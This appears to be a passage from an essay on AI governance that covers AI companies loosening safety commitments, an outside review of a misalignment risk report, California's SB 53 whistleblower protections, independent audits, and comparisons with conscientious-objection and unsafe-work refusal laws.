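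Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Thompson rejected the same excuse from officials. OpenAI can say the same about Anthropic, and the American government can say it about China. Competition may be a good reason to think that a lone pause would achieve little, but it can't justify all of them carrying on with nobody responsible.

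Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now consider safety commitments by any AI company worthless. The latter view goes too far, given Anthropic's training delay in November. But an institution with no binding rule still depends on the conscience of its leaders.

Outside inspection has limits too. METR's October 2026 review examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. But it called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and after seeing material that Anthropic withheld from the public, it thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. METR can publish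 its findings, but it cannot make Anthropic act on them.

Governments also change their priorities. Singhal notes that in 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and turned it towards national security and crime. He objects that laws like California's SB 53 require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks but let them write the frameworks themselves, so the developers still decide which risks are tolerable. GovAI says that such frameworks, which began as voluntary promises, helped lay the foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. But under SB 53 a company may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change with a justification, and the state then enforces the weaker version.

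Someone inside has to notice when this happens and be willing to object.

### Who may report a danger under SB 53

Since January 2026, SB 53 has applied to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies may not punish covered employees for reporting a danger or use contracts to stop them from reporting one.

SB 53 protects only whistleblowers whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. The law counts a single incident as a catastrophe if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, a threshold far below extinction. Covered employees can report to California's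 Attorney General, federal authorities, their own managers, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

That list does not include journalists or the public. Daniel Kokotajlo's story came out through a reporter, and Jacob Coxon's warning through X. Even if Coxon had gone to the Attorney General, his work on pretraining might not have made him a covered employee, and the race he complained about, which everybody could see, might not have counted as a specific danger. The law is much better suited to someone who has found a concealed test result than to someone who thinks the whole enterprise is reckless.

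Companies with over $500 million in annual revenue must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee every month on the investigation and tell their directors about such reports at least every quarter. This may be the most useful part of the law for an ordinary employee, because directors can't easily claim later that they didn't know. If a company retaliates, the employee can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

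An older California law forbids employers to punish employees in any job for reporting a suspected violation of the law to the government, or for refusing to take part in one. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, the older law arguably also protects an engineer who refuses to help break one. But she loses that protection if the company first rewrites the framework to allow the work, so dropping a safety promise may also weaken employees' legal right to refuse.

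### Audits need informants, and informants need auditors

A state that relies on employees to find violations of its laws shifts part of its job onto people who have to notice the problem, risk their careers and perhaps spend years in court. Audits can reduce that burden. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois passed the first state law requiring large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028. That is a long wait given how fast AI is advancing.

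An auditor can inspect a company without relying on an employee's courage, but she may not know where to look. Suppose a company ran 1,000 safety tests and misreported five of them. An auditor who rechecks 50 at random has about a 23 percent chance of finding at least one of the five. If an employee tells her which tests to recheck, she will almost certainly find them. If the audit was going to happen anyway, the employee only has to answer a question truthfully, which takes much less courage than bringing documents to the Attorney General.

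This also gets around Thompson's difficulty about overseers, because the auditor provides the independence and the employee provides the knowledge. It works only if employees may speak to auditors in private and the auditor doesn't depend on the company for her next contract.

The size of penalties also matters. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company large enough to face them. An employee who risks her career to report a violation might reasonably wonder whether so small a fine will change what her employer does.

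### A legal right to refuse

Whistleblower laws protect people who speak out, but few laws protect someone who declines a lawful task because she thinks it is dangerous. The union at Google DeepMind asked for a right to refuse work on moral grounds. Other fields have such rights, though what happens after a refusal differs considerably among them.

Under the Abortion Act 1967, nobody in Britain has a duty to participate in an abortion they object to on grounds of conscience, unless it is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. In 2014 two Glasgow midwives argued that this also let them refuse to supervise and support staff caring for abortion patients. The UK Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that the right covers only hands-on participation. A similar rule for AI would also have to define which work counts as participation. It might cover a researcher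 who designs a training run but not an engineer who keeps the data centre cool.

The British right protects the objector but does nothing to stop the procedure. Ontario's workplace safety law aims to address the danger itself. A worker may refuse a task if she has reason to believe it endangers her or another worker, and her employer must then investigate with a workers' representative present. If she still has reasonable grounds to refuse after that, a government inspector must be called in to decide whether the task is dangerous. In the meantime, the employer may give the task to another worker only after telling him that she refused and why.

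That last rule deals with replaceability more directly than anything in AI law. The employer can still look for a replacement, but the replacement learns about the danger before starting and can refuse too. The first worker's refusal also brings in an inspector who can order changes, so she doesn't need to persuade 25 colleagues or 100 million strangers.

Ontario's right to refuse unsafe work covers danger to workers rather than the public, and it works best for hazards an inspector can examine, such as a faulty machine. An inspector who visits an AI company may find that nobody can tell whether a model is safe. A right to refuse at AI companies would also need limits, because a few employees could use it to delay safety work or settle a grudge. A company might accept a narrow version that applied only to training or releasing models above a set capability level and required employees to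 give their reasons in writing.

Without the inspector, a right to refuse would change little for the engineer. The company would let her refuse, give the task to someone else and train the model on schedule. SB 53 is closer to such a right than to Ontario's law. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of employees' reports, but the law doesn't require the government to investigate any particular report, or the company to stop work during an investigation.
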